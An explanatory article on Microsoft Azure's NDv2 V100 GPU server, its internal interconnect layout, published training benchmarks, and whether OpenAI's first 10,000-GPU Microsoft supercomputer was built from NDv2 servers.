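# Azure NDv2 and the First Microsoft–OpenAI Supercomputer

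## What the NDv2 was, according to Microsoft and NVIDIA

The NDv2 is a server that Microsoft rents out through Azure, its cloud computing service, for training AI models and running scientific simulations. Each one has eight V100s, data-centre GPUs that NVIDIA released in 2017, and a fast network link that lets customers join many servers into one cluster. Microsoft offered the NDv2 as a preview in November 2019 and opened it to general use in March 2020. At its Build conference in May 2020, Microsoft announced a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs that it had built for OpenAI, the laboratory behind the language model GPT-3.

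Some of the details Microsoft published about OpenAI's first supercomputer do not fit the NDv2, although people who write about AI hardware often describe the NDv2 as its building block. That description is plausible because the dates are close and Microsoft built both. Neither company has published the supercomputer's full specification, so checking whether it consisted of NDv2 servers means comparing the published details with what an NDv2 contained.

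### Why large models need many linked GPUs

A GPU (graphics processing unit) does many arithmetic operations in parallel. This suits it to training language models, which consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Engineers count this work in FLOPs (floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications) and measure a chip's speed in FLOP/s, the number it can do each second. *Evaluating Modern GPU Interconnect* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2019) gives the theoretical peak of a V100 as about 14.9 trillion FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers.

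Even at that speed, one GPU would need many years to train a large model, and the model might not fit in its memory. Megatron, a language model of the period, had 8.3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, they fill 16.6 GB, more than half the memory of a 32 GB V100, and training needs several times that amount for intermediate results. Models were also growing quickly. HPCwire (2019) reported that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, cited an OpenAI estimate in a keynote that the computation behind leading models was doubling every three and a half months, or about elevenfold a year.

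The usual remedy is to spread the work across many GPUs. In the simplest version, each GPU holds a copy of the model, processes its own share of the training examples, and calculates a gradient, which is a list of small corrections to all the parameters. The copies must stay identical, so before the next step the GPUs add up their gradients and each receives the total. This exchange is called an all-reduce, and a GPU that has finished its arithmetic may have to wait for it to end. When a model is too large for one GPU, engineers split it across several, which must then also exchange results within each step.

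In *Synthesizing Optimal Collective Algorithms* (2021), Cai, Musuvathi and colleagues, several of them from Microsoft Research, found that all-reduce took up 30% of Megatron's training time when they split the model across GPUs. They describe the time to send a message of L bytes over a link as α + Lβ, where α is a fixed delay and β is the time per byte. The time for a small message depends mostly on the delay, and the time for a large one mostly on bandwidth (the amount of data a link can carry per second). Messages in training range from a few kilobytes for one layer of a model to a few gigabytes for the whole model.

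Data in a GPU cluster can travel over several kinds of link:

- PCIe is the general-purpose connection between processors, GPUs and network cards inside a server. It is slow by the standards of a GPU and often holds GPU programs back.
- NVLink is NVIDIA's faster, direct connection between GPUs in the same server.
- InfiniBand is a fast, low-delay network that connects servers in a cluster.

Another feature, GPUDirect RDMA, lets the network card read and write GPU memory directly over PCIe, without involving the main processor, as Li and colleagues explain. Without it, data leaving a GPU first goes into the server's main memory, and the network card reads it from there.

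### The parts of an NDv2

Microsoft sells the NDv2 in one size, the ND40rs_v2. Customers rent it as an instance, meaning one virtual machine, with all eight GPUs. *Standard_ND40rs_v2*, a page on the price-tracking site CloudPrice, explains that the N in the name stands for GPU, the D for deep learning, the 40 for the number of processor cores, the r for RDMA (the ability to read and write another machine's memory across the network) and the s for a class of fast storage. The figures below come from Microsoft's *Updated NDv2-series*.

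| Part | ND40rs_v2 | Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8 NVIDIA V100s with 32 GB each, 256 GB in total | The arithmetic of training |
| Processor cores | 40 Intel Xeon Platinum 8168 cores | Running programs, preparing data, directing the GPUs |
| Main memory | 672 GiB | Holding data on its way to and from the GPUs |
| Local disk | 2,948 GiB of temporary solid-state storage | Keeping working files close at hand |
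| Links among the GPUs | NVLink | Exchanges inside the server |
| Cluster network | 100 Gb/s InfiniBand, of the generation known as EDR | Exchanges with other NDv2 servers |
| Ordinary network | 24 Gb/s | All other traffic |

A specification like this is good evidence of what Microsoft sold, because customers could check the parts on the machines they rented. It is poor evidence of performance, since Microsoft gives the ordinary network's speed as an upper limit, does not guarantee it, and warns that actual speed depends on congestion, workload and settings. The specification also does not identify the customers, so it cannot be used to show that OpenAI's system included an NDv2.

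All eight GPUs in an instance share one InfiniBand link. Microsoft also allows up to eight network interfaces per instance, but these do not correspond to individual GPUs. The company gives 24 Gb/s as their combined limit, so they belong to the ordinary network, which is separate from InfiniBand.

An earlier preview version, the ND40s_v2, had V100s with 16 GB of memory. Its name lacks the "r", which by Azure's naming convention means that it had no RDMA network. Microsoft withdrew it during preview in favour of the 32 GB model, so descriptions of the NDv2 with 16 GB GPUs refer to this preview version.

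### How the eight GPUs connect

Each V100 has six NVLink connections, each carrying 25 GB/s in each direction. (Some documents give 50 GB/s, which counts both directions.) A GPU using all six can send 150 GB/s. Six connections are too few to link a GPU directly to each of the other seven in an eight-GPU server, so the designers have to choose which pairs to join and whether to double up the busiest routes.

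NVIDIA made that choice for the DGX-1, its own server with eight V100s. Cai and colleagues describe the layout as two groups of four. Each GPU has a direct link to the other three in its group and to one GPU in the other group. It therefore reaches four of the other seven directly, and 12 of the 28 possible pairs have no direct link. Half of the 16 linked pairs have a double connection, which uses all six connections on every GPU.

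NVLink does not automatically route data between two GPUs that lack a direct link. The software has to specify another GPU to relay the data. Li and colleagues found that on the V100 version of the DGX-1, this roughly tripled the delay from about 9 millionths of a second.

The all-reduce helps explain the layout. The double connections form a ring through all eight GPUs, and the single connections form another. Since every link works in both directions, software can treat them as six separate rings. NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, splits the data into six parts and passes one part around each ring. Cai and colleagues analyze the all-gather, in which every GPU starts with L bytes and ends with the data from all eight. The ring method has seven steps and takes 7α + (7/6)Lβ. No method can reduce the second term, because each GPU must receive 7L bytes through six incoming links. But the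 researchers' software found a method that reduces the fixed delays, with three steps and a total time of 3α + (7/6)Lβ. Using this hardware well therefore depends on software that fits its exact wiring.

Engineers commonly assume the NDv2 has the same NVLink layout as the DGX-1. Microsoft's specification is consistent with that but does not confirm it, because it describes the GPUs only as "NVLINK-connected" and gives no diagram. The NDv2 differs from the DGX-1 that Li and colleagues tested, which had a different Intel processor and the 16 GB version of the V100.

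### The link between servers

Data moves much more slowly between servers than within one. Network makers quote speeds in bits and GPU makers in bytes, so the InfiniBand link's 100 Gb/s must be divided by eight to compare it with NVLink. The result, 12.5 GB/s, is half the speed of a single NVLink connection, and eight GPUs have to share it. If all of them send data out of the server at once, each gets about 1.6 GB/s, roughly a hundredth of what it can send over NVLink. At these peak rates, sending a gigabyte of gradients takes 40 milliseconds over one NVLink connection, 80 over the InfiniBand link and about 330 over the ordinary network.

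The product documents do not make clear whether the NDv2 benefited from GPUDirect RDMA. Microsoft's overview of the ND family lists the feature for the successor with NVIDIA's A100 GPUs and for later models. The entry for the NDv2 mentions only support for the main InfiniBand protocols, including those that NCCL uses.

Microsoft has also published two different speeds for the link itself. The launch notice, *NDv2-Series VMs are now Generally Available* (2020), gives 100 Gb/s, as the specification does. *Azure offers the most scalable GPU VM in the cloud* (Pruitt, 2021), a post on a Microsoft engineering blog, gives the NDv2 a single 200 Gb/s link using HDR, a later generation of InfiniBand. The post introduced the NDv2's A100 successor, which has a 200 Gb/s link for each of its eight GPUs, and said it offered up to eight times the interconnect performance. That multiple is correct only if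 the NDv2 had a 200 Gb/s link, since with 100 Gb/s it would be sixteen.

The lower figure is better supported because it appears in the product announcement and in the specification that customers relied on, while the higher one comes from a passing remark about an older machine. The same sentence of Pruitt's post calls the NDv2 Microsoft's first deep learning offering, although Azure had an earlier ND series, with NVIDIA's P40 GPUs, that Microsoft also describes as designed for deep learning. The discrepancy in network speed matters because speed per server is one of the few figures that Microsoft released about the OpenAI system.

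### Launch and advertised scale

NVIDIA and Microsoft presented the NDv2 on 18 November 2019 at SC19, the annual supercomputing conference, in Denver. NVIDIA's *Scalable GPU-Accelerated Supercomputer in the Microsoft Azure Cloud* (2019) emphasized the system's size. Customers could rent up to 100 instances, with 800 V100s in total, on one InfiniBand network, without spending months installing such a machine. NVIDIA added that the largest deployments ranked among the world's fastest supercomputers. Such claims usually rest on the TOP500, which ranks supercomputers twice a year by their speed on a standard test called Linpack, but the announcement gave no Linpack result. Its main evidence was a trial in which engineers trained the language model BERT on 64 instances.

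The server was less unusual than the clusters. As HPCwire noted, Amazon's cloud service already rented out V100s with 100 Gb/s of network bandwidth. Amazon had announced them a year earlier.

Microsoft made the NDv2 generally available on 4 March 2020, in two US regions and Western Europe. It now described "supercomputer-sized clusters" without giving a maximum size. If the limit of 800 GPUs still applied, the 10,000-GPU system announced in May was more than twelve times as large as the largest cluster a customer could order. That would make it less likely that OpenAI simply rented the public product in bulk, though Microsoft may have built a much larger private cluster from the same servers. Neither launch announcement mentions OpenAI.

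### Price and current status

CloudPrice lists the ND40rs_v2 at $22.032 an hour, or about $2.75 per GPU, in the East US and West US 2 regions, running Linux with no long-term commitment. The price in the most expensive region is $30.49. Vantage's *ND40rs v2* page lists the same starting price, and about $4.07 an hour for spot instances, the spare capacity that cloud companies sell at a discount. At the standard rate, a full cluster of 100 instances would cost around $2,200 an hour. These are undated list prices collected by outside price-tracking companies, so they can't be used to infer what Microsoft charged in 2020, let alone what OpenAI paid.

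It is unclear whether Microsoft still rents out the NDv2. Microsoft's page for the series has no retirement notice, and CloudPrice lists prices for it, but neither page is dated. PowerShell Gallery's *data/UpgradePath.json*, a data file in a public library of scripts, marks the NDv2 as retired on 30 September 2025. Microsoft retired the NCv3, Azure's other V100 series, on the same date, with extensions in some regions to as late as June 2026. The official notice covers only four NCv3 sizes, so the compiler of the file may have confused the two series. Naili's *Clarification Needed* (2025), a thread on Microsoft's support forum, supports this reading. Two people replied that September, one of them a moderator for Microsoft, and both named only the NCv3 as due for retirement, though the question was about A100 servers.

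A listing is also weak evidence that a series is still available. Microsoft shut down the P40 series on 6 September 2023, according to its *Migrate your ND series virtual machines by September 6, 2023*, but its overview of the ND family still describes that series alongside much newer machines, and Vantage still lists the P40 sizes among its variants. The NDv2 has probably remained available longer than the NCv3, but no statement from Microsoft confirms this.

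## What measurements on V100 clusters showed

Training software rarely reaches the peak speeds in a hardware specification. Between 2019 and 2021, engineers and researchers timed training runs on NDv2 instances and similar V100 servers. Their results show how much time the GPUs spent exchanging data rather than computing, and settle whether the NDv2 had GPUDirect RDMA, which the product documents left unclear.

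### The three-hour BERT run

The BERT trial that NVIDIA reported at the NDv2's launch took roughly three hours on 64 instances, or 512 GPUs. Engineers from NVIDIA and Microsoft ran it on a pre-release version of the cluster. NVIDIA attributed the result partly to NCCL and the InfiniBand network.

That time is hard to judge because NVIDIA left out most of the details. It did not specify which of BERT's two main sizes the engineers trained, BERT-Base (110 million parameters) or BERT-Large (340 million). It also omitted the batch size (the number of examples processed between updates) and the finished model's accuracy. It gave no time for a smaller cluster, so readers can't tell how much each added instance helped. Microsoft's *New Azure HPC and partner offerings at Supercomputing 19* announced the same preview without an NDv2 benchmark.

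Microsoft (2020) published a much fuller account of training BERT-Large with DeepSpeed, its software library for large models. Its engineers trained the model until it scored 90.5 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. This took 33 hours and 13 minutes on 16 V100s, 144 minutes on 256 and 44 minutes on 1,024. NVIDIA's software took 236 minutes on 256 V100s and 67 minutes on 1,024.

The NDv2 run took three hours on 512 GPUs, or 1,536 GPU-hours. If it also trained BERT-Large to about that standard, it used a third to a half more GPU time than NVIDIA's software, which took about 1,010 GPU-hours on the 256-GPU cluster and 1,140 on the larger one. The network is one possible reason. The DeepSpeed runs used NVIDIA's DGX-2 servers, and in a record run on a version of that server, NVIDIA had one InfiniBand adapter for every two GPUs, against one for every eight in the NDv2. But if the engineers trained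 BERT-Base, a much smaller job, the NDv2's result was a good deal worse than this comparison suggests. The run shows that 64 instances could train one model together, but not how efficiently they did it.

### Mapping the inside of an NDv2

Shah, Chidambaram and colleagues (2021), in *TACCL*, examined NDv2 instances directly. The team, which included several people from Microsoft Research, was building a program that finds efficient routes for exchanges such as the all-reduce, so they needed to know how the parts of the server connect. They describe the NVLink layout as known to match the DGX-1's, stating this more definitely than Microsoft's specification does. The PCIe layout was undocumented, and the virtual machine hid it by making all eight GPUs and the network card appear to connect directly to one processor. The numbering of the GPUs also varied between instances.

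The researchers worked out the layout by timing transfers. Two transfers that share a connection slow each other down, so a drop in speed reveals a shared path. They ran three tests:

1. To find which of the two processors was nearer the network card, they sent data from each processor to the card and back and compared the delays.
2. To find which GPUs shared a PCIe switch (a device that joins several parts to one connection), they copied data from pairs of GPUs to a processor at the same time and looked for pairs that slowed down.
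3. To find which GPUs shared a switch with the network card, they kept the card busy and looked for GPUs whose copies to the processor slowed down.

Researchers concluded from measurements that each processor has two PCIe switches with two GPUs on each, and that the network card is connected to one of those four switches. Six of the eight GPUs therefore don't share a switch with the card.

Shah and colleagues also report that GPUDirect RDMA was not enabled on these machines. All traffic between servers therefore passed through main memory and crossed PCIe twice at each end. The connections between the PCIe switches and the CPUs became congested because several GPUs and the network card shared them. Software that did not account for this layout could not avoid the congestion, so its speed varied widely.

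This is strong evidence about the public product, since the researchers tested it themselves and some of them worked for the company that sold it. It is weaker evidence about any private Microsoft cluster, because "not enabled" may describe a setting rather than a hardware limit, and Microsoft could have enabled the feature for a system with a single customer. Such settings can greatly affect performance. On the NC24rs_v3, another of Azure's V100 machines, Microsoft found that BERT-Large training ran 75% faster with SR-IOV, a feature that gives a virtual machine more direct access to the network card.

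### The cost of a transfer

To describe the speed of each link, Shah and colleagues used the same formula as Cai and colleagues:

time = α + β × size

They separated the two terms by sending n pieces of data one after another, which incurs the fixed delay α for each piece, and then sending all n together, which incurs it once. The last two columns below convert β into a speed and compare it with the peak.

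| Link in the NDv2 | α (fixed delay) | β (time per megabyte) | Speed implied by β | Peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One NVLink connection | 0.7 µs | 46 µs | 21.7 GB/s | 25 GB/s |
| InfiniBand | 1.7 µs | 106 µs | 9.4 GB/s | 12.5 GB/s |

(A microsecond, µs, is a millionth of a second.)

On InfiniBand, two 32 KB pieces take about 10 µs if sent separately and 8.3 µs if sent as one, because each message adds a fixed delay. For messages below about 16 KB, this delay exceeds the time spent moving the data. In the researchers' BERT tests, a typical all-reduce involved about 2 MB, and the delay is less than 1% of the total time for a single message of that size.

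InfiniBand reached about three quarters of its peak speed. Measurements on a DGX-2 gave the same values, so the shortfall was not peculiar to the NDv2. But the formula covers only a single transfer without congestion. In training, eight GPUs compete for one network card, and transfers can take much longer than the formula predicts.

### Faster training on the same hardware

NCCL's ring method sends as many transfers over the slow links between servers as over the fast ones inside them. Shah and colleagues' program accounted for this difference. In each NDv2, it used one GPU to send data to other servers and another to receive it, both on the same PCIe switch as the network card. The other GPUs exchanged data with these two over NVLink, which kept most of the traffic off the crowded PCIe connections.

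The table gives the speed of the new routes as a multiple of NCCL's. The ranges cover different message sizes for the exchanges and different batch sizes for training.

| Test | Two instances (16 GPUs) | Four instances (32 GPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| All-gather | 1.12 to 3.4 | 1.10 to 2.2 |
| All-reduce, larger messages | 1.28 to 2.7 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| Training BERT | 1.12 to 2.36 | 1.07 to 1.74 |
| Training Transformer-XL, another language model | 1.11 to 1.94 | 1.02 to 1.44 |

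On two instances, BERT trained 1.12 to 2.36 times as fast when researchers changed only the communication software. In the best case, communication must have taken at least 58% of the original training time, because better routing could not have saved more time than communication took. Training time depends heavily on software as well as the server, so it is a poor way to identify the hardware behind a result.

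### How much of each step went to the all-reduce

Tang, Gan and colleagues (2021) measured that share directly in *1-bit Adam*. They were developing a way to compress gradients before GPUs exchange them, and first timed BERT-Large training without compression. One of their clusters had eight V100s per server and 100 Gb/s EDR InfiniBand, like the NDv2.

They do not name the NDv2, however, and the cluster may have been a different machine. One version of their compression software for InfiniBand used GPUDirect features, which would be an odd choice for servers with GPUDirect RDMA turned off. They also measured the InfiniBand link running close to its theoretical peak, whereas Shah and colleagues measured about 75% of the peak on the NDv2. Neither point is conclusive, since the two teams used different tests.

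| Servers | GPUs | Examples per step | All-reduce | Whole step | All-reduce share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 128 | 28 ms | 178 ms | 16% |
| 2 | 16 | 256 | 184 ms | 332 ms | 55% |
| 4 | 32 | 512 | 297 ms | 446 ms | 67% |
| 8 | 64 | 64 | 316 ms | 423 ms | 75% |
| 8 | 64 | 1,024 | 336 ms | 487 ms | 69% |
| 8 | 64 | 4,096 | 340 ms | 765 ms | 44% |

Adding a second server makes the largest difference, because gradients then have to cross the network and the all-reduce takes six and a half times as long. With 16 examples per GPU, one server processed about 720 examples a second, while eight servers processed about 2,100, only 2.9 times as many.

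Larger batches reduce the problem. In the last row, each GPU processed four sets of 16 examples before exchanging gradients. The all-reduce took almost the same time as before but covered four times as many examples, and the cluster processed about 5,350 examples a second. *1-bit LAMB* (Li, Awan and colleagues, 2021) reports results for larger batches on the same kind of cluster, using 16 servers and a training method designed for large batches. The all-reduce took 52% of each step with batches of about 8,000 examples and 16% with about 64,000. Engineers cannot always use batches that large, because some training methods learn more slowly with them. Adam, the standard method for BERT, begins to do so at about 16,000 examples.

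### A worked example of the all-reduce

A calculation shows how much of this time the InfiniBand link can account for. BERT-Large has 340 million parameters, so its gradients take up 0.68 GB at two bytes each. Suppose there are eight servers, and the GPUs in each server first add up their gradients over NVLink, so that only one set per server crosses the network.

In a ring all-reduce, each server divides its set into eight pieces of 85 MB. It sends one piece to the next server in the ring, which adds its own values and passes the result on. After seven rounds, each server holds the finished total for one piece. Seven more rounds carry these totals to all the others. Each server has then sent 14 pieces, or 1.19 GB. For n servers, the general formula is:

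data sent per server = 2 × (n − 1) / n × size of the gradients

At the link's peak of 12.5 GB/s, sending 1.19 GB would take about 95 ms. Tang and colleagues measured 316 to 340 ms, around three and a half times as long. Even at the slower rate Shah and colleagues found on the NDv2, the transfer would take only 126 ms.

The gap is proportionally about the same on smaller clusters. The formula gives 54 ms for two servers and 82 ms for four, but the measured times were 184 and 297 ms. The exchange therefore slowed in proportion to the data sent, as if the link carried about 3.5 GB/s. This suggests a bottleneck in moving data rather than fixed delays, which should grow with the number of rounds.

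The researchers' other cluster had four V100s per server and an Ethernet network that delivered only 4.1 Gb/s, and there the network link was clearly the bottleneck. For 16 of those servers the formula gives 2.5 seconds, close to the 2.2 to 2.3 seconds Tang and colleagues measured. On the InfiniBand cluster, something besides the link must have taken most of the time. Crowded PCIe connections and copies through main memory are plausible causes, but the published timings do not separate them. GPUs may also have spent some of the time waiting for slower ones. For an all-reduce inside a single server, Li, Awan and colleagues recorded 167 ms, while Tang and colleagues had recorded 28 ms for a model of the same size.

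At 400 Gb/s per server, the figure Microsoft gave for OpenAI's system, the ideal time falls to about 24 ms. Real training would not necessarily have sped up fourfold, because a faster link would not remove bottlenecks elsewhere in the server. Supplying 400 Gb/s would also take about four PCIe connections of that generation, while the NDv2's network card had one. Shah and colleagues put the capacity of each connection at about 13 GB/s, just enough for one 100 Gb/s link.

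### The successor's network

Microsoft removed several of these limits in the NDv2's successor, the ND A100 v4. Its eight 200 Gb/s InfiniBand links, one for each GPU, total 1.6 Tb/s per instance. Computing speed rose much less: Microsoft expected most customers to see two to three times that of V100 machines. The specification, Microsoft's *ND A100 v4-series*, also lists support for GPUDirect RDMA. (Its introduction gives the speeds as 1.6 TB/s and 200 GB/s, but the list of features below has eight links of 200 gigabits, so the capital B is an error.)

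*MVAPICH2 on Azure HPC and AI Clusters* (Jose, 2021), a set of slides from Microsoft, shows that the new server again has four PCIe switches with two GPUs on each, but every switch now also has two network cards. Data can pass from a GPU to a card without going through main memory, and all eight GPU–card pairs can run at full speed at once. Microsoft also supplied a file describing the layout to NCCL, so users no longer had to work it out themselves.

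Jose's slides include all-reduce tests on as many as 1,571 of these servers, with 12,568 GPUs. The detailed V100 measurements come from far smaller clusters. Shah and colleagues timed training on at most 32 GPUs, and the two compression studies timed InfiniBand runs on at most 128. These small tests suited most users, since jobs of up to 32 GPUs made up 93.7% of all jobs on one internal Microsoft V100 cluster in the second half of 2021. OpenAI's system was much larger, with 10,000 GPUs. The percentages measured for BERT cannot be applied to GPT-3, because GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as BERT-Large, and training it requires extra communication to split the model across GPUs.

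## What the companies disclosed about OpenAI's system

Researchers could test the NDv2 because Microsoft rented it to anyone. Only OpenAI used the 10,000-GPU system, so outsiders know about its hardware only from company statements, papers by OpenAI staff and press reports. These sources establish the type of GPU, but several other details differ from the NDv2 or remain unknown.

### The 2019 agreement

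On 22 July 2019, Microsoft (2019) announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI and an exclusive partnership to build new supercomputing technologies in Azure. GeekWire later reported more of the terms, using court exhibits from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against both companies. It reported that Microsoft received exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology in return for its investment, and that it had an option to invest another $1 billion.

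The exhibits show that Microsoft had turned down an earlier request of similar size. In 2017 Musk asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for 10,000 servers with the latest NVIDIA GPUs to train a program that played the video game Dota 2. A Microsoft cloud executive told Nadella that the cost "frankly makes it a non-starter", and OpenAI went to Google instead.

By June 2019 Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, was worried that Google had pulled ahead in training large models. Scott and the finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote a memo, later a trial exhibit, asking the board to approve the investment in OpenAI. According to GeekWire, Scott argued that Azure needed a "frontier AI workload", meaning a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what infrastructure to build. In emails published as *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), Nadella promised to "ensure our infra folks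 execute".

The reported terms do not specify a GPU, a server or a network, but they do show that Microsoft expected the work to change its products. Bass (2023) reported in *The insanely powerful supercomputer Microsoft built for AI workloads* that Microsoft had nothing like what OpenAI needed when it agreed to build the supercomputer.

### The Build announcement

In May 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built the system with OpenAI and for OpenAI's exclusive use. It published three figures about the hardware:

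- more than 285,000 CPU cores
- 10,000 GPUs
- 400 Gb/s of network connectivity for each GPU server

Microsoft also placed the system among the world's five fastest publicly disclosed supercomputers, but did not give a benchmark score, the names of the chip makers or the number of GPUs in each server. The Register's *Microsoft claims it has spun up a top-five AI supercomputer* reports that a Microsoft spokesperson declined to provide the benchmark speed and had "no information to share on types [of chips] used at the moment", and that OpenAI had nothing to add.

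The phrase "each GPU server" suggests that the system also had servers without GPUs. "Network connectivity" could mean four 100 Gb/s links, two 200 Gb/s links or some other combination, and the announcement did not mention InfiniBand. In a 2023 account of its work with OpenAI, Microsoft wrote that it had linked thousands of NVIDIA GPUs by InfiniBand. The first system very likely used InfiniBand too, although that account covers several years of construction.

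### Evidence of shared parts

The best-known argument for a connection with the NDv2 comes from the Build announcement, in which Microsoft told customers who did not need a dedicated supercomputer that Azure offered "the same set of AI accelerators and networks" as OpenAI's system. The NDv2 is the natural candidate because it was Azure's main product at the time with many V100s on an InfiniBand network. But two servers can have the same GPUs and networks and still differ in their processors, memory and number of network cards.

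Evidence that the GPUs were V100s came the same month. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported that all its models were trained on V100s in part of a "high-bandwidth cluster provided by Microsoft". The paper did not name the cluster, but Microsoft wrote in August 2020 that OpenAI had used the supercomputer to produce GPT-3. Together, the two statements show that at least part of the system had V100s. The clearest confirmation for the whole system is a slide by Azure's technology chief, Russinovich, in *Inside Microsoft AI hardware innovation*, which lists "10,000 V100 GPUs" beside the date May 2020.

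GPT-3 would have needed several servers with either version of the V100, so its size does not show which one OpenAI had. At two bytes each, the model's 175 billion parameters fill 350 GB. An NDv2 has 256 GB of GPU memory, and a server with eight 16 GB V100s has 128 GB. Brown and colleagues divided the model both within and between layers, and chose the division partly to reduce traffic between servers.

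A later interview more broadly supports a common design. Morgan, of the trade publication The Next Platform, asked Nidhi Chappell, who ran Azure's supercomputing business, whether OpenAI's training ran on ordinary Azure machines or separate infrastructure. She said that everything ran on Azure's public infrastructure and that this had been "intentional from the get-go". Microsoft used the same building blocks for all customers and varied the number it supplied.

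Chappell joined Microsoft in June 2019, just before the OpenAI deal, and was in a good position to know. But the interview took place in 2023, when Microsoft was introducing servers with NVIDIA's H100, two generations after the V100, and Chappell did not mention the 2020 system or the NDv2. Microsoft's public offering had also grown since 2020. By 2023, customers could rent 4,000 GPUs on one InfiniBand network, which Chappell doubted had been possible two years earlier.

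Eric Boyd, another Microsoft executive, described the early work differently. In the company's 2023 account, he recalled that Microsoft had needed to build "special purpose clusters" for large training jobs, with OpenAI as an early test. That style of infrastructure later became standard. His description is consistent with a first system that differed from the products of its time and a common design that came later.

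### The network gap

The clearest evidence that OpenAI's system did not use NDv2 servers is its network speed. Microsoft gave 400 Gb/s for each of OpenAI's GPU servers, four times the 100 Gb/s in the NDv2's specification. A Microsoft engineering blog later gave 200 Gb/s for the NDv2, which is still half the OpenAI figure. The two figures would match if the blog was right and Microsoft had counted traffic in both directions for OpenAI's system. Both assumptions are doubtful because the specification contradicts the blog and network makers normally quote the speed in one direction.

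A modified NDv2 is more plausible. In the public version, only one of the four PCIe switches has a network card. If Microsoft had put a 100 Gb/s card on every switch, each server would have had exactly 400 Gb/s. It would have had the same GPUs as the public NDv2 and much the same layout, but customers could not rent this version. No published document confirms that Microsoft did this.

### Intel or AMD processors

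In an update to its article, The Register cited unnamed "sources in the industry" who said that OpenAI's supercomputer used V100s and AMD's second-generation Epyc server processors, known as Rome. The NDv2 has Intel processors. Later evidence confirmed the V100s, which makes the sources' claim about the processors somewhat more credible, although the V100 was an easy guess in May 2020.

Another hint came from AMD, which tweeted about the supercomputer. Some people took this as a sign that the machine used AMD processors. TechRadar's *Is AMD inside Microsoft’s new OpenAI supercomputer?* reports that Microsoft did not answer when the site asked who had made the processors. AMD would have had little reason to celebrate a rival's sale, but the tweet does not establish whose processors were used.

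The Register attributed the AMD chips to the supercomputer as a whole, so even if its report is correct, Microsoft could have used AMD processors in the servers without GPUs and Intel processors beside the V100s. There is also weak evidence that the GPU servers didn't use AMD. When Microsoft launched the NDv2's A100 successor in August 2020, it described the Rome-based server as "all-new", which would be odd if OpenAI had already been using a similar Rome server for months, unless Microsoft meant only that it was new to the public.

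### What the core count can show

The total of 285,000 cores is not enough to determine whether the system used Intel or AMD processors. If every GPU server held eight GPUs, as the NDv2 does, the system would have had 1,250 GPU servers. The table compares NDv2s with servers that have two 64-core AMD processors, the largest in the Rome range.

| GPU server | Cores per server | Cores in 1,250 servers | Cores left to reach 285,000 |
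|---|---|---|---|
| NDv2 | 40 | 50,000 | 235,000 |
| Server with two 64-core AMD processors | 128 | 160,000 | 125,000 |

To supply all the cores, the GPU servers would have needed 228 each, far more than two Rome processors provide. With either type of GPU server, many of the cores must therefore have come from servers without GPUs. Microsoft did not say how many of those there were, so the total number of cores fits both types equally well.

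OpenAI could use the extra CPU cores for its research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, often in a simulated world that runs on CPUs. The Register noted that OpenAI's Dota 2 program had used more than 128,000 CPU cores with 256 GPUs, or about 500 cores per GPU, compared with about 28 in the 2020 system. Training a language model takes far fewer, so the large total probably reflects the range of OpenAI's work more than the design of its GPU servers.

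### OpenAI's account of its clusters

*Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes*, a January 2021 post by OpenAI engineers Eric Sigler and Benjamin Chess, describes how the laboratory ran its computing cluster using Kubernetes, a program that assigns jobs to a cluster's machines, or nodes. Both engineers had co-written the GPT-3 paper.

Some of what OpenAI's engineers wrote suggests that the company used Azure much as other customers did. Its nodes were virtual machines, and the engineers watched for notices that the cloud provider was about to restart one for maintenance. They also used the networking tools for Azure's scale sets, a standard feature for managing groups of virtual machines. The clusters had separate GPU and CPU-only hosts, which is consistent with the core-count arithmetic.

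Another detail fits the NDv2 less well. Sigler and Chess wrote that GPUs could communicate directly with the network card through GPUDirect, which the NDv2 instances in Shah and colleagues' tests could not do. OpenAI also had full bisection bandwidth, meaning that if half the machines in a cluster sent data to the other half, all could do so at full speed. This bandwidth depends on the switches and cables between servers, so Microsoft could have provided it using NDv2s or any other server.

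The post does not name a particular cluster. Sigler and Chess listed GPT-3 among the models their infrastructure had supported, but the hardware they described was that of their "current clusters" in early 2021. Microsoft had offered a preview of its A100 servers, which support GPUDirect RDMA, five months earlier. The 7,500 nodes also cannot be matched to the 2020 system. With eight GPUs each, they would have held 60,000 GPUs, six times the announced total, so if this was the same system, most of its nodes had no GPUs. The post shows that OpenAI had GPUDirect RDMA, which the public NDv2 lacked, by early 2021, but does not show that OpenAI had it when training GPT-3.

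### The 16 GB GPUs behind DALL-E

*Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021) gives more detail about the GPUs. It describes DALL-E, OpenAI's first system for generating images from text. OpenAI trained the 12-billion-parameter model on 1,024 V100s with 16 GB of memory each. Each machine had eight GPUs, which makes 128 machines. An earlier stage, which trained a smaller model to compress the images, used 64 GPUs of the same kind.

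At two bytes per parameter, the model took up about 24 GB, too much for one 16 GB GPU, so the researchers split the parameters among the eight GPUs in each machine. Each GPU fetched the parameters it lacked shortly before it needed them. A 32 GB V100 could have held all the parameters, but not everything else that training requires.

These were not standard NDv2s, which have 32 GB V100s. The withdrawn preview version had 16 GB GPUs but no RDMA network, so it is unlikely to have been the basis for a cluster of this size.

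Ramesh and colleagues also wrote that data moved much more slowly between machines than within them, and that the all-reduce between machines was the main bottleneck. This does not identify the network, because the gap would be large even at 400 Gb/s per server, though smaller than on an NDv2. Eight GPUs sending at once would get 6.25 GB/s each, compared with 150 GB/s over NVLink.

The ring formula from the BERT example implies that each of the 128 machines would have to send about 48 GB to combine a full set of gradients. That takes at least 3.8 seconds at 100 Gb/s and just under one second at 400 Gb/s. The researchers compressed the gradients by about 86%, which would cut these times to roughly 0.5 and 0.13 seconds, a worthwhile reduction at either speed.

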